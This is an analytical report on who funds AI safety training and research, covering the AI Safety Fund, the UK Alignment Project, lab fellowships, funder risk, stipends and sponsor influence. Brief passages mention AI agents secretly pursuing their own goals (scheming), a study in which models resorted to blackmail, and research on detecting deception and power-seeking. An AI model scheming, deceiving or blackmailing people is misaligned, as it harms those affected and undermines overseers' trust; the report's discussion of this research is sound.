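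The grants look respectable. Apollo Research, for example, received money to build monitors that detect scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues its own goals. The University of Illinois is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer, and its results could well embarrass one of the funders.

But most of the 11 projects test models or build tools for overseeing them, work the companies need anyway. Judging by their titles, none evaluates whether the companies' safety policies are good enough. The founders had settled on the subject in 2023, and the calls for proposals under Meridian stayed close to it, so the Forum's takeover didn't cause this. Even a fully independent administrator can choose only among proposals that fit the subject the donors agreed on.

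Two earlier grants show more clearly what the fund pays for. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes the first, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, as 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, with original photographs and microscope images. A model that does well on the test might be able to help someone carry out dangerous work. For the second grant, Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. As of June 2025, it had not published them, pending a review of whether they could help an attacker.

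SecureBio and Nemesys are also among the 11 later grantees. Regulators, academics and the companies can all use the virology test, so the money serves the public. But it went to specialists for a specific product, and any training was incidental.

The fund probably has well under $5 million left, because the first round and the running costs also came out of the original sum. The Forum plans to spend the rest on narrowly defined projects on urgent problems, and its page lists no new contributions.

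### How the Alignment Project chooses

Outsiders can see much more of how the Alignment Project works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, philanthropists, investors and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Six more backers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, joined in February 2026 and brought the total to £27 million.

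The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* and its answers to applicants' questions describe the selection process:

1. Applicants send in a short expression of interest. AISI's "research sponsors" judge whether it is relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and whether the team can deliver it.
2. Each team on the shortlist spends three or four weeks improving its proposal with a research sponsor.
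3. A separate panel assesses the full proposals. The sponsors take no part, so that nobody judges a proposal they helped to write.
4. A selection board makes the final decisions.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is about one in 13 applications and roughly 60% of the shortlist. The winners came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

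The Alignment Project separates payment from selection much more clearly than the AI Safety Fund now does, except at the final stage. There, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and funders other than AISI may set their own grant terms. A company could therefore influence which projects its money supports. No public record shows whether any company has done so.

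The UK AI Security Institute also has reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. It tells job applicants in *The Alignment Project* that it has "priority access to top models", which requires the companies' cooperation. Still, a government institute has much less reason to protect AI companies than their own association does.

Advisers can also have conflicts of interest. Yoshua Bengio is on the advisory board that guides the project's research focus, and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, won a grant. AISI says it takes conflicts into account from the first stage, and there is no indication that the advisers choose the winners. But in a field this small, it would be hard to find advisers with no connection to any applicant.

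### OpenAI's $7.5 million

OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the fund and nearly half of what the new backers added in February 2026. That could be more than OpenAI itself put into its Superalignment Fast Grants, if Eric Schmidt paid for half of those. The other companies' shares aren't public, so company money makes up at least a fifth of the fund and possibly much more.

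*Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, by OpenAI, says that the company's money doesn't influence the selection process and only increases the number of "already-vetted" projects that the fund can support. At an average of about £450,000 per project, OpenAI's money would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects.

The dates support OpenAI's claim. Shortlisted teams had to submit full proposals by October 15, 2025, and AISI planned to decide in November, about three months before OpenAI announced its grant. The experts had probably finished their assessments before the announcement. OpenAI could still have expressed a preference among the projects that passed, but nothing suggests that it did.

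But the claim covers only that round. In a second round, OpenAI would be a backer from the start and could presumably score applications by its own criteria.

OpenAI also explained why it would pay for research that it doesn't direct. It argued that frontier labs are best placed to do work that requires frontier models and a lot of compute, but have no particular advantage in many other kinds of research. Outsiders can test different assumptions or pursue theoretical ideas that don't fit any company's plans. OpenAI added that today's main methods might stop working as AI advances, and the field would then need research that doesn't rely on them.

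This is a good argument, and it supports pooled funds better than it supports OpenAI's own fellowship, where the company supplies the priorities and the mentors. It is also a change from 2023, when OpenAI mainly wanted outsiders to work on its own team's agenda.

The division of labor is convenient for OpenAI, though, because outsiders work on theory while the labs keep most of the research on their newest models, which is the research most likely to reveal something damaging about a particular product.

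The projects that AISI highlights do fit OpenAI's argument:

- Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI. One of their questions is how a system's behavior changes if its designers decide what it remembers and what it forgets.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers might be able to predict, and perhaps steer, what kind of model they will end up with.
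- LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language, so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue goals of its own.

A company might eventually use any of these, but none is an obvious next step for a business that sells chatbots.

### Students, postdocs and newcomers

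Neither fund seems to have published how much of its money goes to students, postdocs or first-time researchers, so outsiders can't calculate the share. The Alignment Project's rules at least show what was possible. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) covers several kinds of applicant:

- A project can pay PhD students for their work on it, but the grant isn't intended to cover a full four-year doctorate. Students can't lead a project unless the host institution employs them.
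- A project can pay postdocs, and AISI had no preference between spending money on them and spending it on senior researchers' time.
- Independent researchers can apply, usually with a host organization that manages the grant.
- Career changers can apply too, but AISI is less likely to approve them without evidence that they have done relevant work successfully.

Teams can't use the grant for "training and development", because AISI expects them, unlike most fellows, to have the necessary skills already.

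The payment rules also favor established institutions. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team reports on its milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A university can cover a postdoc's salary while it waits for the money, but a new nonprofit may not be able to. AISI also preferred projects to start within about two weeks of signing the agreement. That is easiest for groups that already have their staff, although AISI let applicants allow time for hiring.

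The AI Safety Fund's stated criteria were slightly more open to newcomers. In its cybersecurity call, the fund said it would consider people without a track record if their project was especially promising and well defined, and suggested that they name experienced advisers. But only four of its 11 latest grants went to universities, where students are most likely to be involved.

Many of the newcomers the Alignment Project attracts are probably already researchers but new to AI safety. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two projects and names three people, all professors. Their students may well do much of the work, as is normal at a university. A professor who becomes interested in alignment could also supervise students on it for many years, which might be worth more than a few extra fellowships.

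In the short run, the fund will probably support a modest number of junior researchers. If each of the 60 projects employed one, the total would be 60, less than a third of the number of Anthropic fellows so far. The actual number could easily be two or three times as high, since £450,000 can pay several salaries for a year. These researchers would also get less help from the fund than fellows get from their programs. The research sponsor typically holds a monthly call with each team and leaves daily supervision to the project's leader.

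### Who owns the results

The Alignment Project is more open about ownership than the lab-run fellowships. Grantees own what they produce, while the project gets a free license to use it and sublicense it to others, presumably including the companies that back the project.

The rules on publication are looser. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the project and its funder, and that they should check with the funder before releasing results. A researcher whose grant came from a company could therefore face limits that AISI wouldn't impose. OpenAI hasn't said whether its money came with separate terms.

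### The missing second round

When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the 60 projects in February 2026, it said applications for the next round would open that summer. AISI's *Our priority research areas* still gave that date in mid-March. By mid-August, AISI had replaced this with a notice that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

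The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave no reason, and there doesn't seem to be a public explanation elsewhere. The simplest guess is that it had spent the money. AISI says it awarded over £27 million in the first round, which is the whole fund. A second round would have needed new contributions, and AISI hasn't announced any. Another guess is that it was short of staff, since its researchers helped the shortlisted teams with their proposals and now have 60 projects to follow.

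The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't appear to have opened a successor to the Alignment Project. AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that offers up to £200,000 per project and a program on AI's risks to society, but both are older than the Alignment Project.

The 60 existing projects should keep their funding because they have signed agreements. The people who lost out were those waiting to apply. More than 700 applications had failed in the first round, and AISI had told unsuccessful applicants they could revise their proposals and reapply. A postdoc counting on applying in the summer would have had at most a few months' warning.

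## Whether company money makes training steadier

Every company program described so far depends on short-term commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI commit to one cohort of fellows at a time, and the companies behind the two pooled funds contribute a fixed sum.

| Program | Length of the commitment | Renewals | What would remain without the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants | One round of $10M; grants of one to two years | None | University supervisors and, apparently, grants already awarded |
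| Anthropic Fellows Program | Four months per cohort; no public budget | Several cohorts since the 2025 pilot; next in January 2027 | Published papers and tools; Constellation's staff and office |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | One pilot of under five months | None announced | Constellation's staff and office |
| Astra | Five months per cohort; no known company money | Revived in January 2026; recruiting for 2027 | Nearly everything |
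| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks per cohort; occasional company credits | Three cohorts a year, starting in 2026 | Stipends, staff and mentors from outside the companies |
| AI Safety Fund | A little over $10M in total | No new contributions listed | Signed grants and any money already paid in |
| Alignment Project | £27M for one round | No second round in 2026 | The 60 signed projects and the other backers |

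Among the companies, Anthropic has the best record of renewing its program. When it announced the pilot in 2024, it wrote only of what would happen "if we have subsequent cohorts". It now runs several cohorts a year, and in 2026 it cited the program's success as the reason for expanding it to other teams. Someone who misses one cohort can reasonably expect another within a few months. But this expectation rests on less than two years of experience, all of it during a boom, so nobody has seen what Anthropic would do with the program in a bad year.

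Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Corps* (2026) commits an initial $150 million to a program outside AI safety, which will teach 1,000 people early in their careers to use Claude and pay them to work for a year at American nonprofits. Anthropic has published neither a budget nor a number of future places for its safety fellows.

Philanthropists haven't always made much longer commitments than companies, and have at times funded MATS one cohort at a time. If company money makes training steadier, it must be because programs can now draw on two kinds of funder, since neither kind makes long commitments.

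### Two funders are safer if they fail separately

Coefficient Giving itself wants more donors in the field. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, cites a Coefficient Giving post titled "AI safety and security need more funders".

Suppose, for illustration, that a program's only funder has a 20% chance of withdrawing in a given year. The program then has a 20% chance of losing all its funding. If two funders pay half each, and each has a 20% chance of withdrawing, the chance that both withdraw is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, as long as their decisions are unrelated.

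Real funders often withdraw for the same reasons, so their withdrawals are correlated. The correlation is 0 if the withdrawals are unrelated and 1 if both funders always leave in the same year. If each funder has the same chance *p* of withdrawing and the correlation is *r*, the chance that both withdraw is *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.2 and *r* at 0.5, that is 0.04 + 0.08, or 12%. If one funder leaves, the other has a 60% chance of leaving too.

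| | Lose nothing | Lose half | Lose everything | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One funder | 80% | – | 20% | 20% |
| Two funders, no correlation | 64% | 32% | 4% | 20% |
| Two funders, correlation of 0.5 | 72% | 16% | 12% | 20% |

The expected loss is 20% of the budget in every case, but splitting the budget between two funders makes a total loss rarer. It also raises the chance of losing at least some money, to 36% for two unrelated funders. This is usually a good trade, because a program that loses half its money can run a smaller cohort, while one that loses everything may have to dismiss its staff and give up its office, and can't easily replace either when the money returns.

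The benefit of a second funder shrinks in proportion to its correlation with the first. Adding one reduces the risk of collapse by 16 percentage points if the two are unrelated, but by only 8 if their correlation is 0.5.

No program in the table has two equal funders, though. MATS got nearly all its cash in 2025 from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, so its other donors could keep only a small part of it going. Each of the two lab-run fellowships depends entirely on one company. Company money therefore makes the field's funding more diverse without making any one program much steadier. If Anthropic ended its fellowship, next year's applicants could still try MATS or Astra, where they would face more competition for the same number of places. Anthropic's current fellows would lose their stipends, mentors and compute.

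### How philanthropic money depends on the labs

Much of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes, or will soon come, from people and institutions that own part of an AI company, so philanthropic and company funders are less separate than they look.

Jaan Tallinn, whose money supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's $124 million Series A round in May 2021, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Dustin Moskovitz, who is Coefficient Giving's main funder along with Cari Tuna, invested in the same round. His fortune came from Facebook, now Meta, whose falling share price helped tighten Open Philanthropy's budget in 2022. Meta is now also investing heavily in AI, so a general fall in the value of AI companies could reduce his wealth in more than one way.

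The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case of a separate funder whose money depends on an AI company, because it owns a large stake in OpenAI. If OpenAI lost most of its value, the company would have less to spend on fellows and the foundation would have less to give away. A program that got half its money from each would be nearly as exposed to that loss as one funded by OpenAI alone.

The largest sums may come from Anthropic's founders and employees. Its seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates from reported ownership stakes that this could come to $37.8 billion, though the real figure will change with the share price. Fortune (2026) writes that Anthropic is aiming for a stock market listing at a $2 trillion valuation, which would also make many of its more than 2,500 employees rich.

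Fortune also repeats an Axios report that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if the company someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Anthropic is presumably testing whether candidates care more about the mission or the money, and the question doesn't mean that it expects this to happen. If it did happen, though, that one decision would hurt both kinds of funder at once. The Fellows Program would lose its sponsor, the co-founders would owe 80% of much smaller fortunes, and any Anthropic shares that Tallinn and Moskovitz still held would be worthless.

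The connection is much weaker for money that has left the company. A donor who sells shares and puts the proceeds into a foundation with a wide range of investments no longer depends on one company's share price. The correlation could fall in the years after a listing if donors sell early. Donors who wait for a higher price leave the charities they support exposed to a crash.

There is too little history to measure the correlation between funders, and a single figure would combine two different risks. Trouble inside one company might barely affect most philanthropists, but a collapse in the value of AI companies generally would affect nearly everyone who pays for safety training. Suppose there were a 10% chance each year of a crash bad enough to make every funder tied to the industry withdraw. Adding more such funders could not bring the risk of losing all funding below 10%, but adding a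 government or a donor whose money came from outside the industry could.

### Money that may not arrive, or may arrive badly

Several writers have warned against relying on the coming wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* points out that the gifts are "not yet guaranteed", because the AI bubble could burst or the employees could spend the money on themselves.

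Transformer also describes an argument by a donor named Kaufman that if a lot of money is about to reach the charities you care about, your own dollars are worth more now than next year. This is sensible for one donor, but if many donors follow the same reasoning, they will spend their money before the windfall, and the charities will use it to grow. If the windfall then fails to appear, those charities will have higher costs and fewer donors with money left to give.

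Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, worries about what happens if the money does come. In *The Flood*, he compares it to the yearly flooding of the Nile, when crops withered if Egyptians prepared too little and drowned if they drew too much water. He says only a few advocacy groups in Washington are ready to use large sums, and most of them share a narrow set of tactics. New donors may either give these groups more than they can spend well, and provoke a backlash, or hold back altogether. He wants donors to start building a wider range of organizations now.

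Leicht is writing about political money, and a fellowship is unlikely to provoke a political backlash. But his point about the lack of channels applies to training, where mentors and grantmakers are scarce. A program that doubles in size in a year needs twice as many mentors, and it may have to let some of them go the year after. Large, irregular donations could make a program less stable than small annual ones.

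*Who Funds the Watchdogs* treats concentration as the greater risk. It argues that if even a fraction of the co-founders' money passes through the existing grantmakers, the field will depend even more on a few decisions. Its main example of the danger is Redwood Research, which supplies many of Astra's technical mentors and whose reported revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024.

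The fall in Redwood's revenue may not mean that its funding collapsed. Its tax filing doesn't list the donors or show that any of them withdrew. American nonprofits often record a grant that covers several years as revenue in the first year, so a year with almost no revenue can follow a very good one. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and kept working. Its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years, probably in large part because it transferred $4.3 million to Constellation when the two separated.

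Redwood's case is more useful for showing the value of savings. At its 2024 rate of spending, $6.5 million would last a little over two years. The Long-Term Future Fund had about one month's spending in reserve in July 2023. A reserve protects a program even when all its funders get into trouble at once, which a second funder tied to the same industry can't do. A company that wanted to make training steadier could pay an independent program two years in advance, but none of the companies seems to have done this.

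### Trouble at a single company

Company funding also brings risks. An accident could force a lab to move its staff to other work, or a pause could leave fellows without the models and mentors they need. A new research director could drop the program, and a fall in revenue could lead to a hiring freeze. Philanthropists could usually keep paying through all of these events, so having both kinds of funder helps most in these cases.

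OpenAI has had several such shocks since 2024. The end of the Superalignment team seems to have hurt future applicants more than existing grantees, and the pause of September 2026 had no visible effect on the fellowship. The firing of two potential mentors probably threatened the fellows more directly, and extra money from another donor would not have replaced what those mentors knew.

If a company withdrew, Coefficient Giving might not be able to step in quickly, even with $1 billion to spend in a year, because it has too few people to investigate grants. It could more easily give extra money to MATS, which it already knows, than take over a fellowship built around one company's researchers. Fellows who lost their places mid-project would need help within weeks.

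Nobody has yet observed what happens to a fellowship when the company funding it loses revenue. A fellowship looks easy to cut, since the company has promised nothing beyond the current cohort and no customer would notice. But it is also cheap. Anthropic has probably spent less than $25 million on all its fellows so far, a tiny sum for a company that hopes to be worth $2 trillion. A moderate fall in revenue would probably not end the program for lack of money, but a decision to stop hiring could end it.

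### A company that needs to hire

A company that needs researchers has a reason to keep funding fellowships that philanthropists don't have, because it can hire the fellows. Anthropic says more than a third of past fellows in its Fellows Program have joined the company. Even if its managers lost interest in helping the wider field, they would still want good researchers. This may make the program more durable than OpenAI's Fast Grants, which gave OpenAI no comparable way to try people out.

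The best argument that company money is steady is that companies use fellowships to recruit. That argument holds up well in a scandal or a change of fashion, but much less well in a crash, because a company that has stopped hiring doesn't need a way to recruit. Employees' shares would also be worth less in a crash, so the philanthropic money that might replace company funding could fall at the same time.

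The kind of person a company needs can also change, as Anthropic's new Residency for senior people suggests. If models take over more of the work that new researchers usually do, a fellowship for beginners will become less useful for recruiting. And a company can keep a program but change its purpose. Anthropic's newer tracks include ordinary engineering and work on Claude's abilities, so the number of fellows could stay the same while the number studying safety fell.

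Some organizations can't benefit from AI companies' need to hire. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes Coordinal Research, an independent AI safety group whose founder wrote that there is "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient Giving turned down his request for $1 million, and the AI companies released features similar to the tools he had built. The companies didn't need to hire through Coordinal, and they were competing with him.

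### Do company stipends raise everyone's costs?

Company fellowships may also affect programs that take no company money, by offering those programs' applicants much higher stipends. The table converts the published stipends to monthly amounts.

| Program | Stipend per month | Compute per month |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic safety fellows, 2026 ($3,850 a week) | About $16,700 | About $15,000 |
| Anthropic economics and policy fellows, January 2027 ($4,615 a week) | About $20,000 | Not stated |
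| Astra | $8,400 | Up to $15,000 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | $6,400 | Up to $16,000 in technical tracks, $8,000 in others |

The Astra figures come from Constellation, and the $4,615 comes from a job board's copy of an Anthropic posting. It isn't clear whether Anthropic will pay its safety fellows the same amount. MATS lists a higher stipend for winter 2027 than the $1,250 a week that Larkin lists, and MATS's own figure is more reliable. MATS also provides housing, meals and travel.

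MATS raised its stipend by 28% between its autumn and winter rounds. It may have been responding to competition, since Anthropic had raised its American stipend by 83% for the 2026 cohorts. But MATS's cash donations also more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, so it might have raised the stipend whatever its rivals did. Neither announcement gives a reason.

The increase is affordable. Over 12 weeks it adds about $3,900 per fellow, or roughly $465,000 for a cohort of 120. The same money would pay for 11 more fellows at $40,800 each, Kidd's figure for the cost of an additional place. Matching Anthropic's $3,850 a week would add another $28,500 per fellow, or about $10 million a year for three cohorts of 120, which is nearly half of all the cash MATS received in 2025.

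Company programs could be competing with nonprofits for the same small group of people, which would force nonprofits to pay more and leave donors with fewer researchers for their money. They could also be adding to the field by taking people who would otherwise have had no place.

The evidence so far suggests that company programs add training places rather than just drawing applicants away from independent programs. The selective programs accept only about 3–10% of applicants, so they very probably turn away many people who could do the work. The independent programs have also grown alongside the company ones. MATS moved to three rounds a year in 2026 to expand, and Constellation brought Astra back. If the companies had taken most of the suitable applicants, the nonprofits would have struggled to grow this quickly.

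This is weak evidence about the very best applicants, though. Someone with offers from both Anthropic and MATS would give up more than $10,000 a month by choosing MATS, before counting the housing and meals. Some will do so for a particular mentor or for more independence. Nonprofits could have as many fellows as before but fewer of the ones they most wanted, and counting places wouldn't show the change.

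Pressure to raise pay may now be spreading to people who work on policy. Anthropic's economics and policy fellows are due to receive about three times the MATS stipend. A Conceptual Reasoning Fellow gets at least $25,000 a month. That program can recruit some of the same specialists, though it isn't safety training. Nonprofits used to compete for these specialists mainly with universities and governments, which rarely pay so much.

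The most useful number here would be the share of people who turned down a place at MATS or Astra for a company fellowship, before and after Anthropic raised its pay. A sharp rise would suggest that the programs are competing for the same people. It would also help to know how many company fellows had applied to an independent program and been rejected. If most had, the companies are adding places. Constellation runs Astra and manages applications for Anthropic's safety fellowship, so it could probably count the people who applied to both, if its agreements with applicants and Anthropic allow it.

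Britain may offer a natural test of whether company pay draws people away from other programs. Anthropic lists £3,440 a week there for its economics and policy track in January 2027, 49% more than the £2,310 it offered its safety fellows in 2026. The equivalent increase in America is only 20%. If Anthropic gives its safety fellows the same increases, and company pay does draw people away, MATS, which recruits for both London and Berkeley, should see refusals rise more in London. LASR Labs, which pays about £1,150 a week, should also see more refusals.

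If nonprofits match company pay, they will be more vulnerable in a crash. A reserve that covers two years at today's stipends would run out sooner at higher ones, and a program can't easily cut the pay of fellows who have already moved to Berkeley. Stipends have gone up since Oliver Habryka raised the idea of lowering them as protection against the next shock.

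## Whether sponsors shape what fellows study and where they work

Company money may also affect what fellows study and what they do afterwards. A sponsor can choose the topics, select the fellows, control what they publish, or offer the prospect of a job. Sponsors can have this influence without bad intentions, since even a company that only wanted to train good researchers would have to decide which projects to supervise and whom to admit.

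### Topics

A sponsor's influence is easiest to see in the topics fellows study. Anthropic's fellows pick from projects pitched by its staff, and OpenAI named seven priority areas before it chose any fellows. Mentors propose many of the projects at independent programs too, but those mentors work for many different employers. GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, gives its fellows more freedom. According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025), fellows carry out a governance project "of their choice" under a supervisor.

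*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) suggests a more systematic way to compare programs. Garg collected the publicly listed projects and mentor streams of four independent programs (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labeled each with its research themes. Garg treats each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn, so the full set shows the field's priorities.

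Such a count measures the projects mentors offer rather than the work fellows do, because public lists don't usually show how many fellows each project accepted. To show what difference a sponsor makes, it would also have to be compared with a similar count for the lab-run fellowships. Anthropic lists its fellows' projects on its Alignment Science Blog, so anyone could label them the same way. OpenAI hasn't published such a list.

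The programs' own descriptions allow a rougher comparison. SPAR, which matches newcomers with mentors, listed 137 projects for spring 2026, including technical work on AI control and a study of lessons from other kinds of regulation for people who screen orders for synthetic DNA. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* lists mentors for interpretability and AI control, but also for legal evaluations, geopolitics and the strategy of "middle powers", countries that matter but don't lead in AI. AI Safety Camp, a three-month online program, had a project to start a YouTube channel.

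| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Independent programs that offer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Yes | Not named | MATS, SPAR, Pivotal |
| Control or oversight of AI agents | Yes | Yes | SPAR, Pivotal |
| AI governance | Yes, since 2026 | Not named | GovAI, SPAR, Pivotal |
| Relations between countries | Not named | Not named | Pivotal |
| Communication with the public | Not named | Not named | AI Safety Camp |
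| Theory | Not named | Not named | MATS, through ARC |

A company may still accept a subject described as "Not named", and OpenAI's list in particular is open-ended. But the independent programs together cover more subjects, as one would expect from a larger number of employers.

Business Today lists governance among the subjects open to Anthropic's economics and policy fellows, but neither company advertises a project on whether its own safety policy is good enough, or whether governments should stop it from training a larger model. There is no public record of a fellow proposing such a project and being refused. These projects could be missing simply because mentors propose what they already work on, and few people at a company work on the case for restraining it.

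Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) notes that OpenAI prefers "empirically grounded" work. This is sensible for a program of under five months, since a fellow can run several experiments in that time but may not prove a theoretical result. Theoretical work would be just as hard to finish in a short independent fellowship, so the length of a program may affect what fellows study as much as who pays for it.

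### What company researchers publish

The best available evidence on research topics concerns the companies' own researchers. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories.

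They also searched all the titles and abstracts for words related to harm from AI systems already in use, in areas like medicine, finance and misinformation. If a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution got credit only for its share of the authors. Counted this way, the universities had 3,578 papers on generative AI and the companies had 1,527.

| Area | University papers | Company papers |
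|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 |
| Effects on behavior, such as persuasion and addiction | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Together, these areas made up 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'. None of the papers on behavior dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families had already sued one company over its bots' alleged effects on teenagers. Research on bias, meaning unjustified differences in how a model treats groups of people, came mostly from universities.

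Strauss and colleagues conclude that the companies "severely neglect" these risks. Their numbers better fit the milder conclusion that nearly everyone neglects them, and the companies somewhat more. The gap widens if accuracy is left out, to roughly 3% for the companies against 5% for others, because companies publish a lot about inaccuracy, which makes their products less useful. But the companies gave a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability in general, 16% against 12%.

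A keyword search misses papers that use different words, and the study couldn't count companies' unpublished research. Its data also end in the month Anthropic's first fellows started. The companies' fellows may well have similar gaps in their work, because their mentors come from the same research teams. OpenAI's fellowship could be a partial exception, since its priorities include ethics, privacy and misuse.

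Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts possible future catastrophes ahead of present harms. Much of the philanthropic money in AI safety comes from people who share that philosophy. Replacing company money with theirs might therefore do little to support research on topics such as chatbots in hospitals.

Independent programs can also become too narrow without a sponsor's influence. MATS, when philanthropists were paying nearly all its costs, planned after its winter 2023–24 program to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance", support governance mentors and set up an advisory board for choosing mentors. MATS could correct the imbalance by finding mentors elsewhere, whereas a lab-run fellowship relies mostly on its own staff.

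Company research also influences what fellows study outside the companies' own programs. One SPAR project, led by Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of UC Berkeley, aims to detect signs of deception and power-seeking inside a model before it acts. The behaviors listed in the project description come from Anthropic's work on agentic misalignment, which Anthropic's fellows carried out. Good research normally spreads like this, and there is no sign that Anthropic asked for the project. But a lab that can quickly produce a striking result influences what the field studies next more than its number of fellows would suggest.

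### People

The published selection criteria give no sign that sponsors choose only people who agree with them. A sponsor that did so would have little need to control fellows' topics. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI looked for research ability, technical judgment and the capacity to get things done. OpenAI didn't require particular degrees, and it welcomed people from fields such as social science and privacy. Anthropic's process mostly tests programming.

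Neither company says who makes the final choice of fellows, though OpenAI's mentors hold the last interview. In 2025 Anthropic treated interest in a full-time job there as a sign of a good fit, which would count against someone who thinks nobody should work at a frontier lab. Many people with that view presumably never apply, so even a fair process would produce a group of fellows fairly comfortable with the sponsor.

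Mentors at MATS have a similar say in who gets in, because people apply to them directly. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an applicant's account of several programs, reports 22 hours spent on the MATS application, including 13 on forms for individual mentors' streams. A MATS mentor who works at a company can prefer like-minded applicants just as easily as a mentor in the company's own program. But an applicant rejected by that mentor can still get a place with a mentor at a nonprofit or a government institute.

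The Alignment Project separates the people who help with a proposal from the panel that scores it. A fellowship can't copy this completely, because mentors are unlikely to do a good job of supervising fellows they don't want. But it could let an outside panel choose which applicants the mentors interview.

It would also help if companies checked whether applicants who had publicly criticized them got in as often as others with similar test scores. There may be too few such applicants for a reliable answer, but a company that had admitted several could easily say so.

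### Publication

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the terms that would show whether it can delay or block a fellow's paper. Strauss and colleagues write, without giving figures, that companies that give academics access to their systems typically require them to get approval before publishing. Most fellows, however, have no special access.

A company may also be able to review fellows' papers through their mentors. Many fellows write with a mentor who is an employee, and the company can apply its usual rules to any paper its employees sign. Those rules can cover a paper's tone as well as trade secrets. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) cites leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations staff on certain topics. There is no evidence of a similar instruction to fellows at any company.

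The fellows' papers are the best evidence that sponsors don't heavily control their research. Anthropic published its fellows' blackmail study, in which its own models did badly, and their work on subliminal learning. It would have stopped both if it suppressed every unwelcome result.

These cases rule out a general ban on publishing bad news, but they don't show which findings a sponsor would block. Blackmail was a problem for the whole industry, and a company that reports such a problem first can look responsible. A harder test would be a serious flaw unique to the sponsor's model, found by fellows shortly before the company planned to release a new version. No such case is public, but outsiders probably wouldn't know if a company had blocked publication of such a finding.

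A minority of Anthropic's fellows have not published anything, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic suppressed their work, because research projects often fail and many of the fellows' recent projects are unfinished. Anthropic could remove most of the doubt by releasing a short list of the projects that ended without a publication, with the reason for each.

### Evidence from medicine and universities

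No one has measured how sponsorship affects AI safety fellows, but medical researchers have measured its effect on drug trials for decades. The main summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. The review combined earlier research comparing manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding.

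The sponsored studies reported favorable results about 27% more often than independent ones, and reached favorable conclusions about 34% more often. If half of the independent studies of a treatment reported favorable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The standard checks for poor methods didn't explain the difference. A company can run a trial carefully and still help its product by comparing it with a weak alternative or publishing only the good results.

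The comparison with drug company research applies best to fellows who test something the sponsor sells or relies on. An Anthropic fellow developed a jailbreak defense that the company later used. Anyone who evaluates such a defense can choose attacks that are easy to block, much as a drug company can test its drug against a weak rival treatment. A test by people the company doesn't pay would be stronger evidence than another test by its fellows.

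The comparison with drug trials is much weaker for most other projects. A drug company wants its trial to succeed, while a safety researcher often succeeds by finding a fault. Work on interpretability tools for open models has no result that favors the sponsor the way a successful trial does. Medical researchers could measure sponsorship bias only because they had many trials of similar treatments with different funders. Fellows' projects differ too much to measure it that way, unless several groups deliberately run the same test on the same models.

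The evidence from universities shows how common financial ties are, but not whether they affect findings. Abdalla and Abdalla looked at 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received money from large technology companies, a group that included OpenAI. Of the 33 with known funding who had written about the ethics of AI, 19 (58%) had received such money. That figure rises to 32 of 33 if past jobs and doctoral funding also count.

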